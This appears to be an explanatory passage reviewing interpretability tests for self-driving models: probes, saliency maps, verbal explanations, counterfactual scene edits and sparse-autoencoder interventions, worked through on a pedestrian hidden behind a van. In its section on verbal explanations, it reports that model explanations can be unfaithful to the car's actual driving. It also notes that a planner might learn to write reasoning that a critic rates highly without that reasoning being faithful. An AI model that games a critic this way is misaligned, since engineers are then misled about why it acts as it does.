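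*Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) takes a similar precaution with probes for a driving model's speed, acceleration and driving command. It tests them on whole drives kept out of training and lowers a representation's score if a probe can identify which drive a scene came from.

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained probes on driving policies to predict where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. The policies received lists of vehicles and map data rather than camera images, so the study tested prediction and not vision. The researchers divided the area around the car into 64 squares, and the probe had to choose the one a vehicle would be in. They also trained probes on the raw input and subtracted those scores, to separate what a policy had worked out from what was already easy to read from the input.

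The most worrying result is that, in a policy trained to imitate recorded driving, the probe's signal for the vehicle about to be hit stayed weak and diffuse until the last second before the crash, too late to avoid it. A policy trained by trial and error showed much the same pattern, but the evidence is thinner because it crashed so rarely. A decoded picture of the present could have missed this fault, because it might have shown the other vehicle in the right place while the policy predicted that vehicle's path wrongly. But a good picture could show that a vehicle was half a metre over a lane line, which the probes could not, because each square was 12.5 metres across.

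Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the property being read. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes synthetic tests in which probes could read a property from a network's features with high accuracy although the network's task did not require it. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises a more direct test by Elazar and colleagues, who removed properties from a language network's features and measured the effect on its output. They found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much the network's task depended on it.

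Theodoridis and colleagues found the same gap in vision-language models. The table shows their results for DriveFusionQA, the model tuned for driving scenes. The probes took as input the features that the model uses to choose its answer.

| Question | Model's answers correct | Probe correct | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a pedestrian ahead? | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| How many pedestrians are ahead? | 83% | 82% | 20% |
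| Which of the truck's indicators is on? | 50% | 89% | 50% |
| Which side of the road is the pedestrian on? | 63% | 99% | 50% |
| Which way is the pedestrian walking? | 50% | 67% | 50% |

The features nearly always encoded which side of the road the pedestrian was on, but the model gave the wrong answer more than a third of the time. A picture decoded from the same features would probably have shown the pedestrian on the correct side, so an engineer who saw only the picture would have overrated the model.

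Jeon and colleagues altered a policy's internal prediction for another vehicle. The car's planned path changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy and in 37 of 58 for the one trained by trial and error. So these predictions often affect the plan, though in more than a third of cases they apparently didn't. The researchers also used a probe to read the planned path, so the test doesn't show how the car would have driven.

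A probe's failure is hard to interpret too, because averaging a vision encoder's features can erase information before the probe is applied. Theodoridis and colleagues first averaged each layer's features over the whole image, and their probes could barely detect which indicator was on. When they averaged the left and right parts of the image separately, a probe on one encoder got about 85% of the way from guessing to a perfect score at 5 metres.

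### Attention and saliency maps

An attention map marks the parts of the camera image from which a network takes most of its information. Kim and Canny built one into a steering network. Its encoder turns each image into a grid of features with 200 positions, and the network gives position i the weight

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

where s is a score that the network computes from the features at that position and its memory of earlier frames. The weights add up to 1, and the network multiplies the features by them before it steers. On comma.ai's test footage, the steering was off by 2.44 to 2.56 degrees on average, depending on the settings, compared with 2.54 degrees for a similar network without attention. The map therefore cost nothing in accuracy.

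But a position can have a high weight and still not affect the steering. Kim and Canny give the example of bushes in places where road signs often stand, which the network has to process more closely before it can rule them out. To filter out such areas, they grouped the highlighted parts of the map into patches, blacked out each patch in the camera image in turn, and measured how much worse the steering prediction became. Most patches made no real difference (62% on comma.ai's footage and 58% on motorway recordings from a Hyundai research centre).

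The filter probably makes mistakes too. If the network steers by two lane markings, blacking out either one may not change the steering because the other is still visible, and the filter would then discard both. A black patch on the road is also unusual and could disturb the steering by itself. The test covered only steering, so a pedestrian who made the car brake in a straight line would not have counted as a cause.

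Saliency maps are similar, but engineers can compute them for a network that has no attention built in. The simplest kind is the gradient

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

where x stands for the pixels and S for one of the network's output scores. A large value means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether several kinds of saliency map depend on what a network has learned. In one test they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. In another they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could learn only by memorising. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

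Plain gradients and GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer, passed the test. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps hardly changed after the researchers randomised every layer, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects and needs no training. Two other methods gave mixed results. Randomisation scrambled the pattern of positive and negative values in their maps almost at once, but the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised many layers.

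A map of the kind that failed could trace the pedestrian's head and shoulder accurately even if the network had learned nothing about pedestrians. Newer work still uses these tests. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the random-weights test to its own maps, which changed as they should. An alarm such as ThirdEye, which scores attention maps, would need similar checks.

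Even a map that passes testing shows only where the network is sensitive, not what it has detected there. A bright patch at the front of the van could mean that the network had detected a pedestrian, a post or a wing mirror. A generated picture would at least point to one of these, although the decoder might have filled in that detail without evidence from the network.

### Verbal explanations

Verbal explanations are easier to understand than attention maps. In September 2023 Wayve launched LINGO-1, a model that answers questions about a drive and gives reasons for the car's actions. Fortune (2023) reported that it was about 60% as accurate as people. LINGO-1's successor, LINGO-2, also drives the car. Automotive World's *Driving with Language* reports that Wayve tested it on public roads. According to IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary*, a vision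 network turns the camera images into tokens, the units that a language model processes. The language model then uses these tokens, along with the car's speed and route, to produce a path and a commentary.

A verbal explanation can misdescribe the road or give the wrong reason for the car's driving. Engineers can check for errors about the road by marking the model's answers, much as they would any labelled output. Marcu, Chen and colleagues did this in *LingoQA*, using questions about short driving videos. GPT-4V, an early general-purpose model, answered 59.6% truthfully, compared with 96.6% for people. Current models may well do better.

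Errors in a model's stated reason for an action are harder to find. *SimLingo*, a paper on a driving model that also answers questions, warns that a model's answers can be inconsistent with its behaviour if training doesn't tie them to actions. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes designs in which the text and the planned path come from the same visual features, but the path does not depend on the text. Tesla's Reality View has the same structure, except that it produces a picture instead of text.

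Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested whether writing out its reasoning helps a vision-language model drive. They trained versions of the model on about 50,000 driving samples and scored their driving in a simulation based on real recordings. The full version received camera images and a text description of the car's speed, past movement and route, and wrote out its reasoning before planning. It scored 92.4 out of 100. A version that wrote no reasoning scored 92.6, and one with neither reasoning nor camera images scored 92.5. When the researchers replaced the decision in the full version's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, it still scored 92.2. But a version trained without the text description scored only 79.2, so the models apparently planned mostly from the car's speed, past movement and route.

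The result partly reflects the test. If a model without cameras can score as well as one with them, few of the scenes can have required information that only cameras provide. The other traffic in the simulation also didn't react to the car. Reasoning might matter more in situations such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) measured changes in the path itself. They edited the reasoning that a model had written, for example changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", and had the model plan again from the same camera images. Because any change of wording might shift the path a little, they subtracted the shift that a harmless paraphrase caused:

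effect = shift after the edit − shift after a paraphrase

They also checked whether the unedited path went to the side named in the reasoning. The table gives results for three models, one of them tested on two datasets. Shifts are averages along the planned path.

| Model | Path went to the stated side | Effect of rewriting the decision | Shift after blanking the cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, first dataset | 187 of 202 (93%) | 0.20 m | 2.37 m |
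| AutoVLA, second dataset | 66 of 74 (89%) | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA's explanations predict its direction well, but rewriting them has little effect on its path. The explanations and the path probably both follow from something else, such as the route instruction. Rewriting has the largest effect on Alpamayo-1.5, yet the direction it states predicts its path no better than chance. How accurately an explanation describes the driving therefore doesn't show how much it influences the driving.

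The low scores for the two Alpamayo models may be partly due to how Manalu and colleagues judged direction, which was by where the path ended relative to the car. If the road curves left, a car that nudges right within its lane will still end up to the left of where it was pointing. This could hide many small nudges, though it wouldn't explain why rewriting the decision moved the path only a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did.

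Researchers are trying to train models whose explanations are more faithful. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a planner trained with two rewards, one for accurate paths and one for reasoning that a separate critic network rates as faithful. A language model then judges the results. This could help, but a planner might also learn to write reasoning that the critic rates highly even when it is not faithful.

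Explanations are also short. One of Manalu and colleagues' examples is "Slow down due to upcoming speed bumps", which mentions nothing else in the street. An explanation that leaves out a pedestrian behind a van is therefore very weak evidence that the model missed the pedestrian.

### Where a picture does better and worse

A generated picture is most useful when engineers don't yet know what to look for. Anyone comparing Rathjens and colleagues' reconstruction with the original image could see that a row of bollards had disappeared, though nobody would have trained a probe to check for it. Likewise, Reality View's screen showed a broken branch without needing a category for it. Pictures also let an engineer see where the van, the kerb and the pedestrian are in relation to one another, whereas probes would need a separate set of labels for each fact.

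Pictures are much worse for counting errors, because the decoder's own mistakes get into the count. Let a be the share of pictures in which a pedestrian who was really there is absent, d the rate at which the decoder draws pedestrians that the encoder registered, and f the rate at which it draws ones that the encoder missed. The encoder's true miss rate is then

m = (a − (1 − d)) / (d − f)

In the earlier invented example of people on crutches, d was 60%, f was 10%, and 42.5% of the pictures lacked the person. From these figures, the formula correctly gives a miss rate of 5%.

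But engineers have to estimate d. If the true value of d for people on crutches were 58% instead of 60%, the encoder's miss rate would be 1%, and if d were 62%, the miss rate would be 9%. Measuring a rate near 60% with a standard error of two percentage points takes about 600 scenes in which the encoder is known to have registered the object. Measuring a rate near 98% with the same standard error takes about 50. The decoder is therefore hardest to calibrate for rare objects, which also have the fewest scenes to calibrate it on. Detectors and probes need examples of rare objects too, but their scores don't require this correction.

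Decoders may also leave out small objects, such as distant pedestrians. In Theodoridis and colleagues' images, a pedestrian 30 metres away filled about 0.2% of the frame. A probe for pedestrians is less likely to miss them because it is trained only to detect them. Pictures and probes therefore work well in sequence. An engineer can look through pictures for an unexpected kind of error, then label a few hundred examples and train a probe to estimate how common it is.

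| Method | Labels needed | Can it reveal an unexpected kind of error? | Can it give an error rate? | Evidence that the driving uses the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled outputs | For every object or cell scored | Rarely, though occupancy can include unnamed obstacles | Yes, for the chosen categories | Only if the policy receives the output |
| Probes | For the chosen fact | No | Yes, for that fact, but including the probe's own errors | None without an intervention |
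| Attention and saliency maps | None | Sometimes, such as sensitivity to something irrelevant | No | Some, if blacking out an area changes the driving |
| Verbal explanations | Usually example explanations for training | Sometimes, if the text mentions something odd | Only for statements that somebody marks | Weak, unless rewriting the text changes the path |
| Generative checks | None to train a picture decoder, but true maps for an overhead map | Yes, including wrong layout and unnamed objects | Only with labelled scenes and a correction for the decoder's errors | None without an intervention |

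## Tests that change the scene or the model's internal state

Engineers can test whether the half-hidden pedestrian affects the driving by removing the pedestrian, keeping everything else the same and comparing the two plans. If the car plans to drive at 6 metres per second with the pedestrian there and at 8 without, the pedestrian accounts for the difference. Neither a picture nor a probe can show this effect.

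Keeping everything else the same is the difficult part. It is easiest when a planner receives a list of objects instead of camera images. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, tested a planner of this kind, PlanT 2.0, in the CARLA simulator. In more than 80,000 scenes, they deleted one object at a time from the list, ran the planner again and computed

R = max(Δv / 2.0, Δp / 1.5)

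where Δv is the change in planned speed in metres per second and Δp is the average shift of the planned path in metres. An object counted as relevant if R was above 1. The two divisors come from a noise test. Reordering the list without changing its contents also altered the plan slightly, and 99% of those alterations were smaller than 2.0 metres per second and 1.5 metres.

They then compared R with the planner's attention weights. Attention picked out the relevant objects well on straight roads with one lane in each direction. It was less accurate on wider roads and at junctions, and it tended to mark objects whose removal changed little or nothing.

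Because the threshold is high, the test would class a pedestrian as irrelevant even if the car slowed by 7 km/h for them. Deleting one object at a time can also miss an effect that two objects share, such as a car slowing for two people waiting at the kerb. Kim and Canny's test with blacked-out patches has the same limitation.

A deletion test can be worthless if it removes only objects that were already hidden from the planner. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) gives the example of a filter that hides every object it rates as irrelevant. If engineers test the filter by deleting those same objects, the plan can't change, so the filter gets a perfect score of 1.00 even if it has hidden a pedestrian who mattered. The filter got this score with every planner in the paper. The paper proposes inserting a new object, which the filter has never rated, well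 clear of the car's path and checking whether the plan stays the same.

### Counterfactual images: STEEX and OCTET

Most driving models in this field work from camera images, so engineers have to change the scene by editing the pixels. The edited image is called a counterfactual because it shows what the camera would have recorded if one thing had been different. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes an early method that removed objects from a scene to find which removals changed a decision from "Stop" to "Go".

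Generative networks made it possible to search for a suitable edit automatically. In 2021, Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, in *STEEX*, applied this to a network that classified street images as "move forward" or "stop or slow down". One network first divides the image into regions such as road, car and traffic light. An encoder then describes the appearance of each category c with a code z_c, and a generator G can rebuild the image from the region map S and the codes. Starting from the original codes z⁰, the program looks for new ones that minimise

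L(M(G(S, z)), y) + λ Σ ‖z_c − z_c⁰‖²

where M is the classifier, y is the opposite decision, and L is large when M does not choose y. The second term keeps the changes small.

The search changed the decision more than 99.5% of the time. When Jacob and colleagues let it alter only traffic lights, it turned a light green and the classifier switched to "move forward", although a stopped car was blocking the way. Red or green gleams on buildings could also change the decision. These faults would be dangerous if the classifier were driving a car, which it was not. The high success rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because the search accepts any alteration that changes the decision. It shows what could change a decision, which may not be what determined the original one.

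STEEX keeps every object in place and tends to restyle all the cars at once. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a generator that builds an image from 40 "blobs", each with its own position, size, shape, angle and appearance, so the search can move, add or remove a single car. For a classifier that predicted whether the car could go left, the search found that moving one parked yellow car further left, or adding a double line to the road, reversed the prediction.

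Zemni and colleagues also tested whether such images help people understand a classifier. They trained a classifier for right turns with a deliberate flaw, so that cars on the left also affected its answer. Twenty people saw its decisions with counterfactual images, and 20 saw the decisions alone. On new scenes, the group that saw the images predicted the classifier's answer correctly 70% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the other group. When asked what they had understood, 65% of the people who saw the images mentioned the left side, and nobody in the other group did.

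### Edits that change more than intended

Something other than the visible edit may have changed the model's decision. Browne and Swift (2020) point out in *Semantics and explanation* that searching for a counterfactual image is formally the same as searching for an adversarial example. An adversarial example is an image with changes that cause a network to make a mistake, though people may not notice them. A generator limits the search to images that look like streets, but those images can still contain small unwanted changes. In STEEX, regions outside the target also changed a little because the generator did not rebuild them perfectly. The supplement to *STEEX* notes slight changes to the road texture in images that switched the decision to "stop", and suggests that the classifier may have learned to rely on irrelevant texture. One control is to rebuild the image without the edit and check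 that the decision stays the same.

Newer image editors follow written instructions, and people can check the results. *SparseWAM* (2026) made 1,600 pairs of original and edited images by removing the vehicle ahead, inserting a pedestrian, or changing the scene to night or rain. Two people checked that each edit was complete and realistic and that the road, the other traffic and the viewpoint had not changed. They rejected 1.82% of the edits. Such a check would catch an editor that also deleted a parked car, but probably not one that added a faint texture. That texture could still affect a driving model, since comma.ai's policy learned to steer by distortions that a person might not notice.

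Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, used stricter checks. They erased pedestrians from real street images and filled the gaps with generated background. A separate detector found the pedestrian in every original image but in only 8.5% of the edited ones. They also pasted patches of generated background onto empty road and measured how the plans changed. They estimated from this that editing marks caused at most 5% to 17% of the change in plans that followed a pedestrian's removal.

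With these images, they tested six driving models on 246 scenes from Singapore. The recorded car was standing still in most of the scenes, so they also gave the models false speeds of 4 and 8 metres per second. The relevant cases were the 787, across all models and speeds, in which the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian later walked. Showing the pedestrian produced real avoidance in only 15 of these cases (1.9%). Avoidance counted as real if the plan shifted by at least 0.5 metres on average over 2.5 seconds and gained at least 0.5 metres of clearance.

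Those thresholds are not strict. A car that brakes at a constant rate b falls behind its original plan by an average of

(1/T) ∫ ½bt² dt = bT²/6, with t running from 0 to T

For T = 2.5 seconds this is about 1.04b, so even gentle braking at 0.5 metres per second squared would shift the plan far enough. The false speeds are a better reason for caution, because images from a standing car never occur on the road together with a speed of 8 metres per second, and the model may not respond to them as it normally would.

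Yang and colleagues also darkened and tinted the images without changing anything in the scene. This changed the same models' plans more than removing a pedestrian did. Three of the models planned to drive faster, one of them by 37%, although a careful driver might slow down at night.

### Right actions for the wrong reasons

A driving model can avoid a pedestrian without responding to them. The table shows results from a separate set of street images from Boston and Singapore. The collision columns show the share of cases, at 8 metres per second, in which the planned path ran into the pedestrian's later position.

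| Driving model | Planned distance compared with a human driver's | Collisions with the pedestrian visible | Collisions with the pedestrian erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| Latent TransFuser | 0.79 | 9.9% | 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 32.1% | 29.8% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 1.13 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 40.5% | 36.6% |

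DiffusionDrive has few collisions whether or not it receives an image of the pedestrian. Yang and colleagues conclude that it is safe because it plans to drive only half as far as a person would, and they warn that further training could lengthen its plans and remove this protection. Distance can't be the whole explanation, though, because AutoVLA collides nearly three times as often as Alpamayo-1.5 while planning similar distances.

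Models that state reasons allow a more specific test. Manalu and colleagues remove an object named in the model's reasoning from the camera images, then have the model generate new reasoning and a new path. If the reasoning changes but the path does not, the object probably did not determine the path. They compare any shift in the path with the shift after blanking the cameras, because some models react more strongly than others to any change in the image.

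### Finding features inside a latent

Editing the scene can show that a pedestrian affects the driving, but not which part of the latent carries the effect. To find that part, engineers have to change the latent itself. They can't just delete one number for the pedestrian, because each number usually responds to several unrelated things. A network can store more features than it has numbers by giving each feature a direction, meaning a fixed combination of numbers.

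For example, a latent of two numbers could hold three features, with the directions (1, 0) for a pedestrian, (−0.5, 0.87) for a van and (−0.5, −0.87) for a wet road. A dry street with a pedestrian and a van would give the sum of the first two directions, (0.5, 0.87). But all three directions add up to zero, so two units of pedestrian, two of van and one of wet road would give the same latent. If most features are absent from most scenes, the explanation with the fewest features is usually right.

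Dictionary learning applies this principle to find the directions from data. From many latents z, it learns a matrix D, whose columns are the directions, and for each latent a list of strengths s that is mostly zeros, so that

z ≈ Ds

HOGgles used a pair of such dictionaries to turn features into pictures. A sparse autoencoder learns the dictionary together with a small encoder that computes the strengths in one step:

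s = ReLU(TopK(Wz))

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU removes any negative ones. Training adjusts W and D to reduce ‖z − Ds‖², the error in the rebuilt latent. Researchers name the features only after training, usually by looking at the scenes in which each is most active, and a name such as "pedestrian" may be wrong.

Engineers can then change one feature and leave the others alone. Increasing the strength of feature i by δ gives

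z′ = z + δdᵢ

where dᵢ is the feature's direction. They pass z′ to the policy and see how the plan changes. Some researchers pass on the rebuilt latent, Ds, with the altered strength. This is simpler, but the autoencoder's own errors then affect the driving too.

### Route commands, traffic lights and stop signs

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to a planner that takes input from a single front camera, four seconds of the car's past motion, and a route command of left, right or straight. The planner generates 50 candidate paths and picks the one it predicts will be most accurate. The autoencoder splits the 384 numbers the planner uses to do this into 384 features, with at most 24 active at a time.

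The researchers sorted features that tended to be active in the same scenes into four groups. They labelled each group with the most common route command among its scenes, and this label matched the actual command in 98.3% of all scenes. Accuracy was 99.8% for straight on, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns.

That result is less remarkable than it sounds, because the planner receives the route command as an input and the features only had to preserve it. The published accuracies also imply that the car was going straight in between three-quarters and nine-tenths of the scenes, so always answering "straight" would have been right about that often. Gagvani and colleagues also combined 9,000 images with different commands and past motions. The command and the motion explained 67% of the variation in the features without the image. The image explained 14% by itself and about 19% in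 combination with the other two.

The researchers edited the camera images and kept the other inputs fixed to find features that respond to visual content. They produced 615 edited images from 1,000 scenes, including 193 in which a green light turned red, 145 with an added pedestrian and 46 with an added stop sign. In one example, the red light changed the plan from driving on to a full stop, and a few features changed sharply. In another, the added stop sign was clear, but the planned path became only slightly shorter. Some edits were faulty. One added an oddly placed stop sign and also deleted some parked cars, which alone could have changed the plan.

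The researchers then increased individual features directly. If a feature becomes more active when a red light appears, increasing it should make the car brake. The effect was in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one explains only about 3% of the variation in the other. But some features had strong effects. The best braking feature increased braking in every scene they tried it on, by an average of 0.7 standard deviations at the highest setting.

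The sparse features also helped a small added network choose better among the 50 paths. With them, the network reduced the average path error by 3.44%, compared with 2.74% with the original latent and 2.86% when it learned its own features from scratch. The planner's error was about 1.4 metres, so the sparse features reduced the error by less than a centimetre more than either alternative.

### Switching off three concepts

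In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard placed a sparse autoencoder inside GTRS, a driving model that scores a large set of possible paths. GTRS predicts separate scores for aspects of each path, such as avoiding collisions, obeying traffic lights and making progress. They replaced the strength of a feature, which they call a concept, with its average value and recorded how much each score changed.

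Concepts for "a car ahead" affected all the scores, including the one for obeying traffic lights. GTRS had apparently learned to treat a stopped car ahead as a sign of a red light, since the two often occur together. This could work well in a queue but fail when the self-driving car is first at the light, a case the paper doesn't test.

The researchers also found a concept that lowered several scores at once and two closely related ones. They set all three to zero and tested GTRS on NAVSIM, the planning test based on recorded drives.

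| Score, where 1 is best | With the autoencoder | With three concepts switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding collisions that are the car's fault | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Making progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The fairest baseline is the original model without an autoencoder. It scored 0.524 overall, so the gain was about 0.07, not 0.10. In the example scenes, the altered model replaced fast, risky paths with slower ones that kept to the lane. Some of the safety gain may therefore come from driving a shorter distance, as with DiffusionDrive.

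The experiment lacks a control in which the researchers switch off three random concepts. Such a control would matter because changing only the size of the same type of autoencoder, with no concepts switched off, made the overall score range from 0.418 to 0.552. The three concepts were plausibly harmful, but the score might have improved just because switching them off disturbed the model by the right amount.

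### Letting the car drive on

Yang and colleagues and Gagvani and colleagues tested models that, like GTRS, only had to produce plans. Such tests are open-loop, meaning that a bad plan has no effect on what the cameras show next. In a closed-loop test, the car drives in a simulator, so each plan affects the images that follow. Hu and colleagues intervened on a latent in a closed-loop test of MILE and found that noise in the model's memory lowered its driving score.

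Small delays matter much more in a closed loop. To stop 2 metres short of a pedestrian at distance d, a car travelling at speed v must brake at

b = v² / (2(d − 2))

A car travelling at 30 km/h, 10 metres from a pedestrian, needs to brake at 4.3 metres per second squared, which is firm but manageable. If it does nothing for half a second, it is 5.8 metres away and needs to brake at 9.1 metres per second squared, about the limit of what tyres can provide on dry tarmac. An open-loop test of the first image would show only that the plan had not changed yet, not whether the car would brake hard a moment later or hit the pedestrian.

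Engineers can run the simulation twice from the same starting point, once with a pedestrian and once without. The pedestrian's effect is clearest in the first second or two. After that, the car is in a different position, other drivers respond to it, and the two runs differ for many reasons. The rest of the drive still shows whether adding the pedestrian led to a crash.

The tests also need to vary the van, to show whether the model takes the right action for the wrong reason. A model may have learned to slow down beside every parked van and ignore people. It would pass the test with the pedestrian behind the van, but it would slow down just as much with nobody there, and would not slow for a pedestrian at an open kerb. Four simulations, one for each combination of van and pedestrian present or absent, would separate these cases. The fault is that the model ignores the pedestrian, not that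 it slows for the van, since someone may be hidden behind it.

### The hidden pedestrian, step by step

Engineers could combine all these methods in the parked-van scene. In an invented example, the car is travelling at 30 km/h (8.3 metres per second) and the pedestrian has begun to step out, so a good plan would slow the car.

They first generate 20 pictures from the latent that the policy receives, with new random noise for each. The pedestrian appears in 18 of them. As a control for fill-in, they generate 20 more from the latent for the same street with nobody there, and a pedestrian appears in 2. A probe trained on other streets gives a 94% probability that the original latent contains a pedestrian. So the encoder has very probably registered the pedestrian.

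Next, they remove the pedestrian from the scene. If the driving model has a memory, they have to edit every frame that could still affect its output, which for comma.ai's policy means two seconds of video. The planned speed two seconds ahead rises from 6.0 to 8.1 metres per second. Editing an equally large patch of empty pavement instead raises it to 6.2, so about 1.9 metres per second of the increase is due to the pedestrian and 0.2 to the editing.

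Then they restore the scene and remove the pedestrian from the latent. They could switch off the matching features in a sparse autoencoder, or use the probe. If the probe's score is w·z + b, and c is its typical score on streets with nobody at the kerb, the smallest change that brings the score down to c is

z′ = z − ((w·z + b − c) / ‖w‖²) w

The planned speed rises to 7.7. A change of the same size in a random direction raises it to only 6.1, a difference of 1.6. The part of the latent that the probe uses accounts for roughly 84% of the pedestrian's effect on speed. The engineers would repeat these steps in many scenes, because a single difference of this size would fall within the noise that Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured for PlanT.

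Other results would point to other faults. If the probe can't detect the pedestrian, it gives no direction to remove, so the last four rows have no result for the latent.

| Pedestrian in most pictures? | Probe finds the pedestrian? | Speed rises after removal from the scene? | Speed rises after removal from the latent? | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Yes | Yes | Yes | The encoder registers the pedestrian and the policy slows down for them |
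| Yes or no | Yes | Yes | No | The policy slows down for the pedestrian, but uses a part of the latent that the probe does not |
| Yes or no | Yes | No | Yes | The change to the latent disturbed something else, or the scene edit left traces of the pedestrian |
| Yes or no | Yes | No | No | The encoder registers the pedestrian and the policy does not respond |
| Yes | No | Yes | Not tested | The latent contains the pedestrian in a form that the probe can't read |
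| Yes | No | No | Not tested | The decoder filled the pedestrian in, or the latent contains traces that the policy does not use |
| No | No | Yes | Not tested | The decoder and the probe both missed the pedestrian, or the edit changed something else |
| No | No | No | Not tested | The encoder probably missed the pedestrian |

The pictures are more useful when the probe fails to detect the pedestrian. When the probe succeeds, they mainly test the decoder. If the pedestrian is then missing from the pictures, the decoder is probably too weak to draw someone who is half hidden.

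An unchanged planned speed is the easiest result to misread, because the car may already be slowing for the van or a speed bump. Before blaming the policy, the engineers should repeat the test with the pedestrian in the car's path and no other reason to slow down. If the planned speed still doesn't change even though the probe finds the pedestrian, better cameras won't help. The policy needs training in situations where the car has to brake for a half-hidden pedestrian who steps out.
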